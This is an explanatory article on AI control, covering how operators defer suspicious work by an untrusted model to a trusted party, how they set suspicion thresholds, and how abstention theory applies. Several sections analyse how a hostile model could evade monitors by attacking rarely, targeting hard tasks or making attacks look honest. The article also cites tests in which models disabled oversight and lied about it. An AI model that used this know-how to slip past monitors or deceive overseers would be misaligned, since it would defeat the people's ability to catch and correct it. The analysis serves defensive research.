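# Handing suspicious AI work to a trusted model or person: does it protect against rare, deliberate attacks?

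## What it means to hand suspicious AI work to a trusted party

Deferral to a trusted party is a way of using an AI system that its operators do not fully trust. A capable model does most of the work, and each piece of work gets a score for how suspicious it looks. When the score is high enough, a trusted weaker model or a person takes over the task. The method belongs to AI control, a young field that looks for safeguards that would hold even if the AI were working against its operators. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose treating an untrusted model much as a company treats an employee who might be a spy, by limiting its access, watching what it does and keeping records.

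Operators usually cannot tell whether their model is hostile, and the method does not require them to find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. These tests fall far short of showing that any particular model plans an attack, but they are reason enough to ask what would happen if one did.

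### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a software company asks its AI to write a function that decides which customers may open which files. The AI is the untrusted model, meaning a capable AI that may be deliberately working against its operators. Before the code runs anywhere, a scoring program reads it and gives it a suspicion score, which is higher when the code looks more likely to be an attack. An attack here would be a function that passes the company's ordinary tests but contains a flaw the model put there on purpose.

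The company has chosen a threshold in advance, say 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the function scores 35, the company uses it and nobody looks at it again. If it scores 94, the task goes to the trusted party, a weaker model or a person that the operators assume is not working against them. Deferral means passing a task to the trusted party before the untrusted model's work takes effect. The deferral rate is the share of all tasks that are deferred.

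The check has to come before the action because some actions are irreversible. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, cites an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) that wiped a software company's database in July 2025. Some developers already have a person do this check. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) mentions agents that must wait for the user to confirm a plan before acting on it.

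The trusted model is a weaker one mostly because the evidence for trusting a model tends to be evidence that it is weak. One danger is that the trusted model colludes with the untrusted one and lets its attacks through. According to Shah and colleagues, the simplest defence is to pick a model that is incapable of colluding, which developers can check by testing how well it reasons strategically and how much it understands about its own situation. A model that does badly on those tests will probably also be worse at programming. Even then, the trust remains an assumption. Nobody has confirmed that AI overseers pursue the goals their developers intend, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute counts as a core research gap. The institute also lists the monitoring of smarter, untrusted systems by people and "relatively trusted weaker systems" as an unsolved problem.

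### Redoing the task or reviewing the work

Two things can happen to the function that scored 94. The trusted party may discard it and write its own. This removes any flaw the untrusted model planted, as long as the trusted party works from the original request and borrows nothing from the suspect version, but the company then has a function written by a weaker programmer.

Alternatively, the trusted party reviews the function and decides whether to let it through. When the work is honest and the reviewer approves it, the company keeps the better code. But a reviewer can also approve an attack by mistake. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of attacks that score below the threshold, and let $e$ be the share of deferred attacks that the reviewer wrongly approves. If the trusted party redoes every deferred task, an attack succeeds with probability $m$. If it reviews them, the probability is

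$$m + (1-m)\,e$$

because an attack that fails to slip under the threshold still has a chance of slipping past the reviewer. With a miss rate of 20 percent and a reviewer who approves 30 percent of the attacks that arrive, the chance of success rises from 20 to 44 percent.

There are reasons to expect $e$ to be well above zero. Shah and colleagues assume that supervising a system more capable than oneself is difficult, and gets harder as the gap widens. Human reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data while seeing AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Finding a planted flaw in somebody else's code also takes a great deal of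 effort.

Redoing the work requires a trusted party that can do the job. It can usually redo a single function, but it may be unable to take over from an agent halfway through a long process. Shah and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that is about to drive into a wall, where blocking the agent's action does not help much unless something else can steer. A less capable substitute may be unable to take over safely from a more capable agent, and they suggest regular drills in which the substitute takes control. They also see merit in combining the two responses, so that a safe action replaces the suspicious one while someone examines the original. Careful examination takes a lot of resources, so "audit" below means a careful check of selected work by the trusted party, with a budget that limits the number of checks.

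### What operators gain and what they pay

Safety is the probability that no attack succeeds over a stated set of tasks. The definition includes the size of the set because the chance of a successful attack grows with the number of tasks. If nothing changes, an arrangement that is 99.9 percent safe over a hundred tasks will almost certainly let an attack through over a million tasks.

Usefulness is the value of the work done, as a share of the value the untrusted model would deliver if the operators never deferred a task. If they defer every task, usefulness falls to what the trusted party could deliver alone, and there is little reason to run the untrusted model.

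According to Shah and colleagues, AI control researchers measure usefulness under ordinary conditions and safety under the worst-case assumption that the model is hostile. A company whose model happens to be honest therefore loses usefulness to deferral every day without ever seeing it prevent an attack.

Handing work to a trusted party reduces usefulness mainly through false alarms, which are pieces of honest work that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but misses more attacks. If the trusted party is as capable as the untrusted model, a false alarm wastes only some time, but a weaker party may fail at tasks the untrusted model would get right. If a weaker model can write a correct function for only six in ten of those tasks, redoing a hundred of them after false alarms loses forty correct functions. The loss may well be larger, since honest code that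 looks strange is often code for a strange problem, and weaker programmers do worst on those. Review avoids much of this loss but still takes time. A person can be too slow to serve as the trusted party. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human oversight is often impractical where decisions come too fast, as in chat applications with millions of users.

Research on machine learning has a formal version of this trade. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) sets out a system with two learned parts, a classifier that answers questions and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) writes down what each choice costs. If $Y$ is the right answer, $M$ the expert's answer and $h(X)$ the classifier's answer to the input $X$, the costs are

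$$\text{defer: } \mathbb{I}[M \neq Y] + c_{\text{exp}} \qquad \text{keep: } \mathbb{I}[h(X) \neq Y] + c_{\text{AI}}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the two $c$ terms are extra penalties, for example for the expert's time. The best rejector makes the average cost as low as possible. The term $\mathbb{I}[M \neq Y]$ is where a weaker trusted party makes itself felt, because every additional error it makes raises the price of deferring. Much of the field has had a more comfortable case in mind. *Learning To Help* (2024) observes that earlier papers either treated a rejection as one more possible label or passed the case to a perfect oracle or a human expert.

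### Why one attack in thousands of tasks is a different problem

The attack rate is the share of tasks on which the untrusted model attacks. Suppose the miss rate is 20 percent, the run is 10,000 tasks long, and the trusted party recognises every attack that reaches it. A model that attacks on one task in ten will make about ten attempts in the first hundred tasks, and the chance that all ten score below the threshold is about one in ten million. The operators will almost certainly learn very early in the run that the model is attacking, and can stop using it.

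Now suppose the model attacks once in the whole run, so there is only one chance to catch it. The attack has a one in five chance of succeeding, and if it does, the operators may never find out.

The frequent attacker's first attempt also succeeds one time in five, so rarity does not make an individual attack harder to catch. When attacks are rare, though, the operators lose the correction that would otherwise have followed. Shah and colleagues rely on this kind of correction when they discuss AI overseers that might ignore bad behaviour. They argue that an overseer that ignores a certain behaviour half the time still flags it the other half, which is likely enough to train the behaviour away or expose the model. The argument is a good one, but it applies only to behaviour that happens more than once.

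How much this matters depends on the damage one successful attack can do. If the company can repair the damage in an afternoon, the operators can tolerate a few successes and learn from them. Shah and colleagues call this approach "observe and mitigate" and consider it right for most risks of a new technology. They reject it for risks that could significantly harm humanity, because waiting for the first example would be too dangerous.

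Because attacks are rare, the operators may also have no real examples to use in improving the scoring program and estimating its miss rate. Shah and colleagues suggest making artificial attacks by slightly altering real work, so that the overseer under test cannot tell the artificial cases from the genuine ones. Whether these attacks resemble what a hostile model would do is a matter of judgement. The work that reaches the trusted party is also nearly all honest. If the company defers 5 percent of its 10,000 tasks, a reviewer reads 500 pieces of code to find at most one attack. The prevalence, which is the share of inspected items that contain what the inspector is looking for, is then at most 0.2 percent.

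The cost formula above has the same problem because it uses averages. If one task in 10,000 is attacked, each attack would have to count as 100 ordinary errors to contribute as much to the average as an ordinary error rate of 1 percent. Someone has to choose that weight, because it can't be estimated from past data that contains no attacks.

### Honest errors and deliberate acts

Engineers had a method for handing difficult cases to someone else long before anyone worried about hostile models. In this method, called abstention, a system declines to answer or act on an input it cannot handle reliably. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of abstention back to 1970 and distinguishes two reasons for it: ambiguity and novelty. For a program that reads handwritten digits, a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, so the program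 should hand it off. A letter Q is novel because the training data contained nothing like it, and any digit the program names will be wrong. Novelty of this kind is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was built on and those it receives in use.

A common rule for abstaining uses the program's own confidence. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) presents a version in which the program assigns a probability to every possible label and abstains if the highest is too low. Raising the required confidence means fewer errors and more abstentions. Formally, this works like a threshold on a suspicion score, except that the program abstains when confidence is low rather than handing off work when suspicion is high.

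The resemblance is misleading because the two scores have to detect different things. Abstention guards against unintentional errors, which often come with signs of uncertainty, such as two labels with similar probabilities or an input far from anything in the training data. The untrusted model in the coding example can write a sound function to control access to files, because such functions are routine. If it deliberately plants a flaw, it does so on a familiar input, so there is no reason to expect a measure of its uncertainty to rise.

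Shah and colleagues make the same distinction between mistakes, where the system did not know that its output would cause harm its developers did not intend, and misalignment, where it did. They use "know" broadly, to cover anything in the model or its training that could in principle predict the harm, including habits the model could not put into words. The two also need different remedies, because greater capability reduces mistakes but gives a hostile system more ways to avoid notice. Methods for estimating uncertainty usually assume that the thing they measure does not react to them, but an untrusted model may understand that its work is being judged and behave differently.

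The distinction between honest error and deliberate attack is less clear when a model has a trigger, an input or circumstance that switches it to a different, hidden behaviour. Shah and colleagues expect models to behave well in situations that training covered thoroughly, so trouble is more likely with rare inputs and changed conditions. A system that notices unfamiliar inputs might also notice an unusual trigger. Methods built for honest error could therefore help somewhat against a deliberate act, but not if the trigger looks like ordinary work.

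Researchers have also tested such arrangements directly, in code-writing and agent tasks. The results generally match what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says about monitoring and control tools as a whole, which is that they are often effective but imperfect, especially against attacks built to make them fail. The following sections rely on theory and on evidence from other settings, and do not give the designs or figures of these tests.

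## How a suspicion threshold trades safety against usefulness

A suspicion score has no effect until the operators choose a threshold. If they knew how likely an attack was at each score and how good or bad each outcome would be, they could calculate the best threshold with a method that dates from the 1950s.

### The rule that minimises expected cost

Consider one task with suspicion score $s$. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that it is an attack, $L$ the loss if the attack succeeds, and $c$ the cost of deferring the task. Assume for now that the trusted party redoes every deferred task from scratch, which removes any attack. Then $c$ is the value lost because a weaker party did the work. Using the untrusted model's work costs $p(s)L$ on average, so deferring is cheaper when

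$$p(s)\,L > c$$

If a successful attack does as much damage as losing 4,000 tasks, and each deferral loses 0.4 of a task, the operators should defer anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. This rule is correct even though nearly everything they defer will be honest work.

C. K. Chow derived a general version of this rule in 1957, for machines that read figures printed in magnetic ink on business documents, and returned to it in 1970. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both papers. Chow attached a cost to every combination of the true character and the machine's decision, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. One of the available decisions was to reject the character and leave it for special handling. The best machine always picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. When all errors cost the same,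 this means rejecting whenever the probability of the likeliest character falls below $1-t$, with

$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

where $W_e$, $W_r$ and $W_c$ are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading. If a correct reading costs nothing, $t$ is the cost of rejecting divided by the cost of an error, which is the ratio $c/L$ in the rule above.

Chow's machine had to name the character, so it rejected cases in the middle, where two characters looked equally likely. Operators handling suspicious work can only use it or defer it. They have no reason to stop deferring when the suspicion score gets very high, so their rule needs only one threshold.

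The probability $p(s)$ combines two facts, how rare attacks are and how attacks tend to score. Let $\pi$ be the attack rate, $f_1(s)$ the density of scores among attacks and $f_0(s)$ the density among honest work. Bayes' rule then turns the condition for deferring into

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c}{L-c}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among attacks than among honest work. It describes only the scoring program. The right side contains all the terms for how rare attacks are and for the costs.

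This separation is useful because the operators can look for a good score before they agree on how to weigh missed attacks against false alarms. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) builds on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. The lemma shows that, among all rules with the same rate of false alarms, a threshold on the likelihood ratio misses the fewest attacks. Any score that ranks tasks in the same order as the likelihood ratio does equally well, whatever its scale. If the highest scores came mostly from strange but honest code, a single threshold would no longer be the best rule.

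Operators who prefer not to put a number on the harm from an attack could instead cap the share of work they defer or limit the errors they accept. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the corresponding versions of the abstention problem can all be solved by ranking cases by expected loss and rejecting those above a cut-off. Only the position of the cut-off differs between versions. If many cases tie at the cut-off, the best rule may accept some of them at random. A cap on deferrals is natural when people do the checking. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes it as a model of situations where nobody can put a number on the loss from abstaining, but the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the rejected cases.

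### An example with one attack in 10,000 tasks

Suppose, using invented figures, that a run of 10,000 tasks contains one attack. The suspicion scores of honest work follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of attacks follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The average attack then looks more suspicious than about 98 percent of honest work. The trusted party's work is worth 60 percent as much as the untrusted model's, so each deferral loses 0.4 of a task's value.

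With these two distributions, the likelihood ratio at score $s$ is $e^{2s-2}$. It equals 1 at a score of 1, halfway between the two means, and grows by a factor of about 7.4 with each additional point. For a threshold $\tau$, the deferral rate is $1-\Phi(\tau)$ and the miss rate is $\Phi(\tau-2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Usefulness is 1 minus 0.4 times the deferral rate.

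| Deferral rate | Threshold | Miss rate | Usefulness | Attack loss that justifies this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 63% | 99.6% | about 280 tasks |
| 5% | 1.64 | 36% | 98% | about 1,100 tasks |
| 10% | 1.28 | 24% | 96% | about 2,300 tasks |
| 20% | 0.84 | 12% | 92% | about 5,500 tasks |

The last column applies the cost rule in reverse, using the share of work deferred to infer how bad operators consider a successful attack. Operators who defer 5 percent of the work are acting as if a successful attack would be as bad as losing 1,100 tasks. If they believe it would be closer to losing a million tasks, they should defer far more.

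### Reading a safety–usefulness curve

Plotting safety against usefulness for every possible threshold gives a safety–usefulness curve. At one end, the operators defer nothing and get full usefulness but no protection. At the other, they defer everything, so no attack gets through and usefulness is 60 percent. Deferring tasks at random gives a line between these ends, and a scoring program is worth having only if its curve lies above that line. At 98 percent usefulness, random deferral would stop the attack 5 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the score in the example.

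The more tasks the operators defer, the less each additional deferral lowers the miss rate. Deferring the first 1 percent of tasks lowers it by 37 percentage points, but going from 10 to 20 percent lowers it by only 11. Chow's 1970 paper, in Agrawala's collection, gives the general result for recognition errors: the slope of the curve of errors against rejections has the same size as the rejection threshold $t$. Rejection therefore works best at first, and removing the last few errors takes a great many rejections. In the deferral example, the miss rate falls with the deferral rate at a slope equal to the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which is about 3.6 at 5 percent deferral and 0.7 at 20 percent. To bring the miss rate down to 1 percent, the operators would have to defer 63 percent of all tasks, which would leave usefulness at about 75 percent.

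With a better suspicion score, operators would miss fewer attacks while deferring the same amount of work. If the average attack scored 3 instead of 2, operators who deferred 5 percent of the work would miss only 9 percent of attacks. With the original score, they would have to defer 26 percent to do as well. Improving the score, where possible, therefore usually helps more than adjusting the threshold.

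Research on abstention uses a similar curve, the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) summarises such curves by the area underneath, but also reports the area for low coverage alone, because medical and other high-stakes users care more about avoiding errors than about getting many answers. Franc and colleagues interpret the full area as the expected quality of the system if its coverage is picked at random. Operators don't pick coverage at random, however. If they can defer at most 5 percent of tasks, they can't use the part of the curve below 95 percent coverage.

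Comparisons also have to hold the underlying model fixed, as Liang and colleagues stress, because a stronger classifier can make a poor score look good. For deferral, the trusted party has to be held fixed too. If a new scoring program is introduced along with a better trusted model, the trusted model may account for all of the improvement.

### What a measured curve would have to report

A measured curve usually rests on much more evidence about the deferral rate than about the miss rate. The deferral rate is easy to measure because ordinary work supplies thousands of examples. If 500 of 10,000 honest tasks score above the threshold, the true rate is probably between 4.6 and 5.4 percent. Measuring the miss rate requires attacks, which people have to create. If testers write 50 attacks and 18 score below the threshold, the measured miss rate is 36 percent, but the true rate could plausibly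 be anywhere from about 24 to 50 percent, and that range applies only to attacks like the ones they wrote.

Anyone who publishes a safety–usefulness curve should therefore report the number of test attacks, how testers produced them and whether the testers knew how the scoring worked. They should also state the number of tasks and attacks over which the safety figure holds. The example assumes that the trusted party's usefulness is 60 percent on every task, but the tasks that set off false alarms may be unusually hard for it. To measure usefulness properly, testers should have the trusted party do the deferred tasks and count how many it gets right.

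Chow proved that, for the best possible rule, the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold, without knowing which individual cases are errors. This would be useful to operators who have never seen a real attack, but it requires correct probabilities. In another paper in Agrawala's collection, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell estimated the distributions from samples and found that the calculated error rate drastically underestimated the actual one. They had samples from both classes, while these operators have no samples of real attacks.

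Liang and colleagues report that operators usually set a threshold by running the system on a small calibration set and choosing the value that meets a target. Operators can meet a target deferral rate using ordinary work alone, but to meet a target miss rate they need examples of attacks.

### What rarity changes

At 5 percent deferral, the single attack escapes 36 percent of the time. If the model made ten attacks with independent scores, all ten would escape with probability $0.361^{10}$, or about 4 times in 100,000, so at least one would almost certainly be deferred.

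Both assumptions behind that small number can fail. Ten attacks that share a feature the scoring program does not recognise may all score low, and in the extreme case the chance that all ten escape is as high as the chance that a single attack would. The operators also may not notice that they have caught an attack, because a trusted party that discards the suspicious work and writes its own removes the flaw without learning that there was one. Frequent attacks help the operators only if somebody examines the discarded work.

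Noticing an attack is hard because nearly all the deferred work is honest, which is known as the base-rate problem. In the example, about 500 tasks are deferred and the attack is among them with probability 0.64, so only about one deferred task in 780 is an attack. Even a task with a very high score of 4 has only about a 4 percent chance of being an attack, because that score is about 400 times more common among attacks than among honest tasks, but honest tasks are 10,000 times more numerous. The score would have to reach 5.6 before an attack became more likely than not, and hardly any attacks score that high.

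Deferral is still rational under the cost rule, because a 1 in 780 chance of a very damaging attack easily justifies losing 0.4 of a task. But attacks are so rare that a flag alone doesn't justify accusing the model of one. Operators who shut the model down at every flag would do so about 500 times per run, almost always wrongly. People who check hundreds of honest tasks in a row may also become less careful, which later experiments measure.

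Rarity has another effect, on the threshold itself. Suppose a successful attack costs 4,000 tasks. At an attack rate of 1 in 10,000, the right side of the likelihood-ratio condition equals 1, so the best threshold is a score of 1. The operators defer 16 percent of the work and miss 16 percent of attacks. Now suppose attacks are ten times rarer. The right side becomes 10, and the best threshold is

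$$\tau = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 \approx 2.15$$

The deferral rate drops to 1.6 percent, and the miss rate rises from 16 to 56 percent. Only the frequency of the attacks has changed. This would be sensible for an insurer, who has less reason to pay for protection against a hazard that has become ten times less common. The expected loss per 10,000 tasks falls from about 700 tasks at the old threshold to about 290 at the new one.

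### Setting the threshold for the worst case

The insurer's reasoning fails for an untrusted model because, unlike a house fire, the model can choose how often to attack. If it attacks less often, for whatever reason, operators who follow the cost rule set a higher threshold, and each attack it does make is then more likely to succeed.

The operators also have no good way to know the attack rate. A model that has never attacked in 100,000 tasks may be honest, or it may be waiting for a task that matters more. If the operators assume one attack per 100,000 tasks and the model in fact attacks once in the next 10,000, the expected loss for that run is about 2,300 tasks with the higher threshold, compared with about 1,270 with a threshold of 1. That difference is roughly two and a half times what the operators would have saved had they been right.

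Operators can instead assume that the run contains an attack, decide what chance of escape they can accept, and set the threshold to match. If they accept 10 percent, the threshold in the example is 0.72, and they defer about 24 percent of the work and keep 90.5 percent of the usefulness. This calculation doesn't use the attack rate, so a model gains nothing by waiting to attack. The approach fits the worst-case standard for safety that Shah and colleagues describe.

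Operators of an honest model lose 9.5 percent of its value indefinitely, which is plainly too much when $L$ is small. But when the damage would be irreversible, an estimated attack rate is a weak reason to accept a 56 percent miss rate.

This calculation is a worst case only in that it makes no assumption about how often attacks occur. It still assumes that the average attack scores 2. If the average were 1, deferring 5 percent would miss 74 percent of attacks. If attacks scored just like honest work, it would miss 95 percent, the same as deferring at random. A miss rate measured on test attacks supports a worst-case threshold only to the extent that the tests included attacks as hard to spot as the ones a hostile model would make.

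### Review instead of redoing

So far, every deferred attack has failed. Suppose instead that the trusted party reviews the work and wrongly approves 30 percent of the attacks it sees. At 5 percent deferral the escape rate is now

$$0.361 + 0.639 \times 0.3 \approx 0.55$$

More than half of attacks succeed, up from 36 percent. Lowering the threshold helps less than before, because the reviewer misses some attacks. Deferring 20 percent of the work brings the escape rate to 39 percent, and deferring all of it would still let 30 percent of attacks through. Protection against frequent attacks also weakens, as the chance that ten independent attacks all escape rises from 4 to about 270 in 100,000.

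Suppose, however, that reviewing a task reduces useful output by only a tenth of a task, instead of the 0.4 lost by redoing it, and that the reviewer never rejects honest work by mistake. With an attack loss of 4,000 tasks, the best threshold falls to about 0.49. The operators send 31 percent of the work to the reviewer, and 35 percent of attacks escape. Redoing at its own best threshold reduces usefulness by 6.3 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for review, but lets only 16 percent of attacks through. Its total expected loss is lower, at about 1,270 tasks compared with 1,700 for review.

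A less damaging attack or a better reviewer would reverse the result. The result also depends heavily on the 30 percent figure, which is an assumption. Experiments with weaker models and with people give some idea of what the real figure might be.

### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold treats all tasks alike, although the trusted party will be nearly as good as the untrusted model at some and much worse at others. Learning to defer, the approach introduced earlier that trains a rejector, can account for these differences. Inexact probabilities are an older reason for using more than one threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probabilities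 contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

Standard methods for learning how to route cases to experts ask every expert about every training example, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to use experts sparingly. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that asks far less often. It keeps a set of candidate routing rules. For each training example, it picks one expert at random and asks for that expert's result with a probability that depends on how much the candidates disagree. It gives more weight to results it was unlikely to ask for, which keeps the averages unbiased, and it drops candidates that are clearly doing worse than the best one. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of the standard approach with under 40 percent of the expert queries, and the savings grew with the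 number of experts.

That is a real gain for operators whose trusted party is a busy person, but it may not help much with rare attacks. The algorithm is unlikely to consult an expert when all the candidates agree that a task is routine, so a flaw planted in a routine function may never reach one.

Heng and Soh worked on the score instead. They treat abstention as a test between two possibilities, that the classifier is right and that it is wrong, and estimate the likelihood ratio from examples of both. Their methods compare a new image's distance from images the classifier got right with its distance from images it got wrong, whereas older methods measure its distance from the training images. On photographs mixed with sketches and other altered images, this roughly halved the area under the risk–coverage curve, after adjusting for the classifier's own accuracy. On product reviews, the area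 fell only from 13.9 with a standard confidence score to 13.6 with the best combination of scores. With about one labelled image per class, their best score for images still did as well as the strongest earlier one.

A suspicion score should be trained on examples of attacks, because measuring how much a piece of work differs from ordinary work is a poor substitute. Operators would have to use artificial attacks for this.

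A suspicion score also must not depend on the untrusted model's account of itself. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between systems that reject cases independently of the model making the predictions and systems that use that model's output, typically its confidence. They report that the independent design often rejects less accurately because it lacks this information. An untrusted model's output may be misleading, so operators may have to accept the less accurate design.

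Heng and Soh, like DeSalvo and colleagues, assume that cases come from fixed distributions that do not react to the rule, so neither paper models an opponent. Liang and colleagues state a related assumption in a footnote. They assume that samples following no statistical pattern have already been removed, because otherwise coverage and risk would not be properly defined. A single deliberate attack in 10,000 tasks is close to the kind of sample this assumption excludes.

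Suppose half the tasks in the example are routine, where the trusted party is worth 90 percent as much as the untrusted model, and half are hard, where it is worth 30 percent, so the average is still 60 percent. With an attack loss of 4,000 tasks and an attack rate of 1 in 10,000, the cost rule now gives a threshold of 0.31 for routine tasks and 1.28 for hard ones. Compared with a single threshold of 1, this raises usefulness from 93.7 to 94.6 percent and, if the attack falls on a random task, lowers the miss rate from 16 to 14 percent. But the miss rate is 5 percent on routine tasks and 24 percent on hard ones, so if a hostile model attacks only on hard tasks, the learned rule is less safe than the single threshold, though still more useful.

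## What theory guarantees when a system may abstain on unfamiliar inputs

Most methods for learning when to defer assume that the source of the cases does not react to the method. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Beyond Perturbations*. In their model, an opponent who knows exactly how the system works chooses the new inputs, and the system may abstain. They proved that the system can keep its errors rare on any new inputs while seldom abstaining on familiar ones. But the result limits only the average error rate over many inputs, so it is a weak guarantee when the danger is a single act.

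### Why accuracy on arbitrary inputs requires abstaining

A system that must always answer cannot be guaranteed to be accurate on arbitrary inputs. Some inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a program trained on lung scans from before 2019 has no examples of COVID-19. A learned rule also usually gets some inputs wrong, even among those close to its training data. An opponent who finds one such input can submit it repeatedly until nearly every answer is wrong.

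Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the benefit of abstaining with intervals. Suppose the inputs are numbers and the right answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. If the training examples are "yes" at 3 and 7 and "no" at 1 and 9, the interval must start between 1 and 3 and end between 7 and 9. A system that abstains in those two gaps and answers everywhere else makes no errors, whatever numbers it receives.

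Now suppose every training example is a "no". The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, and almost every new number falls in some gap, so a system that abstained whenever it was unsure would abstain on almost everything. The system can avoid this by looking at the new inputs, without their answers, before deciding where to abstain. It picks a number $k$, abstains in any gap that contains more than $k$ new inputs, and answers "no" elsewhere. Because the interval fits inside a single gap, the system makes at most $k$ errors. It therefore abstains if an opponent puts many inputs in one gap, but it can still wrongly answer "no" to a single input placed in the interval.

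### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general problem PQ learning. $P$ is the distribution of familiar inputs and $Q$ is the distribution of new ones, which can be anything. The learner receives $n$ examples from $P$ with their correct answers and $n$ inputs from $Q$ without answers. It produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it will use $h$, and it abstains on the rest. If $f$ is the correct rule, two rates measure its performance:

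$$\text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S] \qquad \text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x) \text{ and } x \in S]$$

A PQ learner keeps the sum of two rates below a chosen $\varepsilon$, with high probability, for every possible $P$ and $Q$. The first is the share of familiar inputs that it rejects, which corresponds roughly to false alarms. The second is the share of new inputs that it accepts and gets wrong.

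The guarantee limits rejections on $P$, although the system will be working on $Q$, because no fixed limit on rejections on $Q$ could hold. If every new input is unfamiliar, rejecting them all may be the right thing to do. The rejection rate on $Q$ can exceed the rate on $P$ by at most the statistical distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If 5 percent of new inputs come from an unfamiliar source and the rest from $P$, the rejection rate rises by at most 5 percentage points.

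The definition lets inputs change in any way, but it also assumes that $f$ stays the same, so the right answer to a given input never changes.

### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm in the same paper, looks for rival rules that fit the training data as well as $h$ does:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that gets every labelled example right.
2. Among the other rules that get every labelled example right, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most new inputs, leaving out those already rejected.
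3. If the two disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, reject every input on which they differ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ on everything that remains.

Errors stay rare because the correct rule $f$ is itself one of the rivals in step 2. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs when the algorithm stopped, $f$ would disagree with it on all of those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

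Rejectron rarely rejects familiar inputs because it never rejects a training example. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and the rejected region is built from at most that many rules. If the rules are simple, a region built from so few of them is unlikely to contain much of $P$ when it contains none of $n$ examples from $P$.

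The theory measures simplicity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval can label the outer two of three points "yes" and the middle one "no". A class with a higher VC dimension can fit more patterns by accident, so it takes more examples to rule out the wrong rules.

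If $d$ is the VC dimension, Rejectron keeps errors to about $\varepsilon$ and rejections to about $d/(n\varepsilon)$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two are equal when $\varepsilon = \sqrt{d/n}$. The full theorem uses

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate is at most $2\varepsilon^*$ and the rejection rate at most $\varepsilon^*$. There is little room for improvement. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes of rules no learner can bring the sum of the two rates below a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. In ordinary learning, where new inputs resemble the old ones, the error falls much faster, at a rate of about $d/n$.

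A small experiment shows how unlabelled test inputs help. The researchers trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters, then built a test set in which half the images were near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a leading abstention method that does not use unlabelled test inputs, had an error rate of about 77 percent on this set, although it did very well when the unfamiliar images were capital letters. A basic version of the new approach trains a program to tell the test images from the training images. It made few errors and rejected few images in both tests, and in the first it had thousands of near-copies to learn from.

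### What the bound permits over 10,000 tasks

An error allowance of 1 percent over 10,000 tasks permits 100 errors, so Rejectron stops as soon as no rival rule disagrees with $h$ on more than 100 tasks. A single bad input that is isolated from the others may produce only one disagreement, which is too few to keep Rejectron running.

Operators could ask for a smaller allowance, but the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowance. The table assumes $d = 100$ and ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

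| Error allowance | Errors permitted in 10,000 tasks | Examples needed if rejections must be equally rare | Examples needed if 10% of familiar inputs may be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 billion | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100 trillion | 1 billion |

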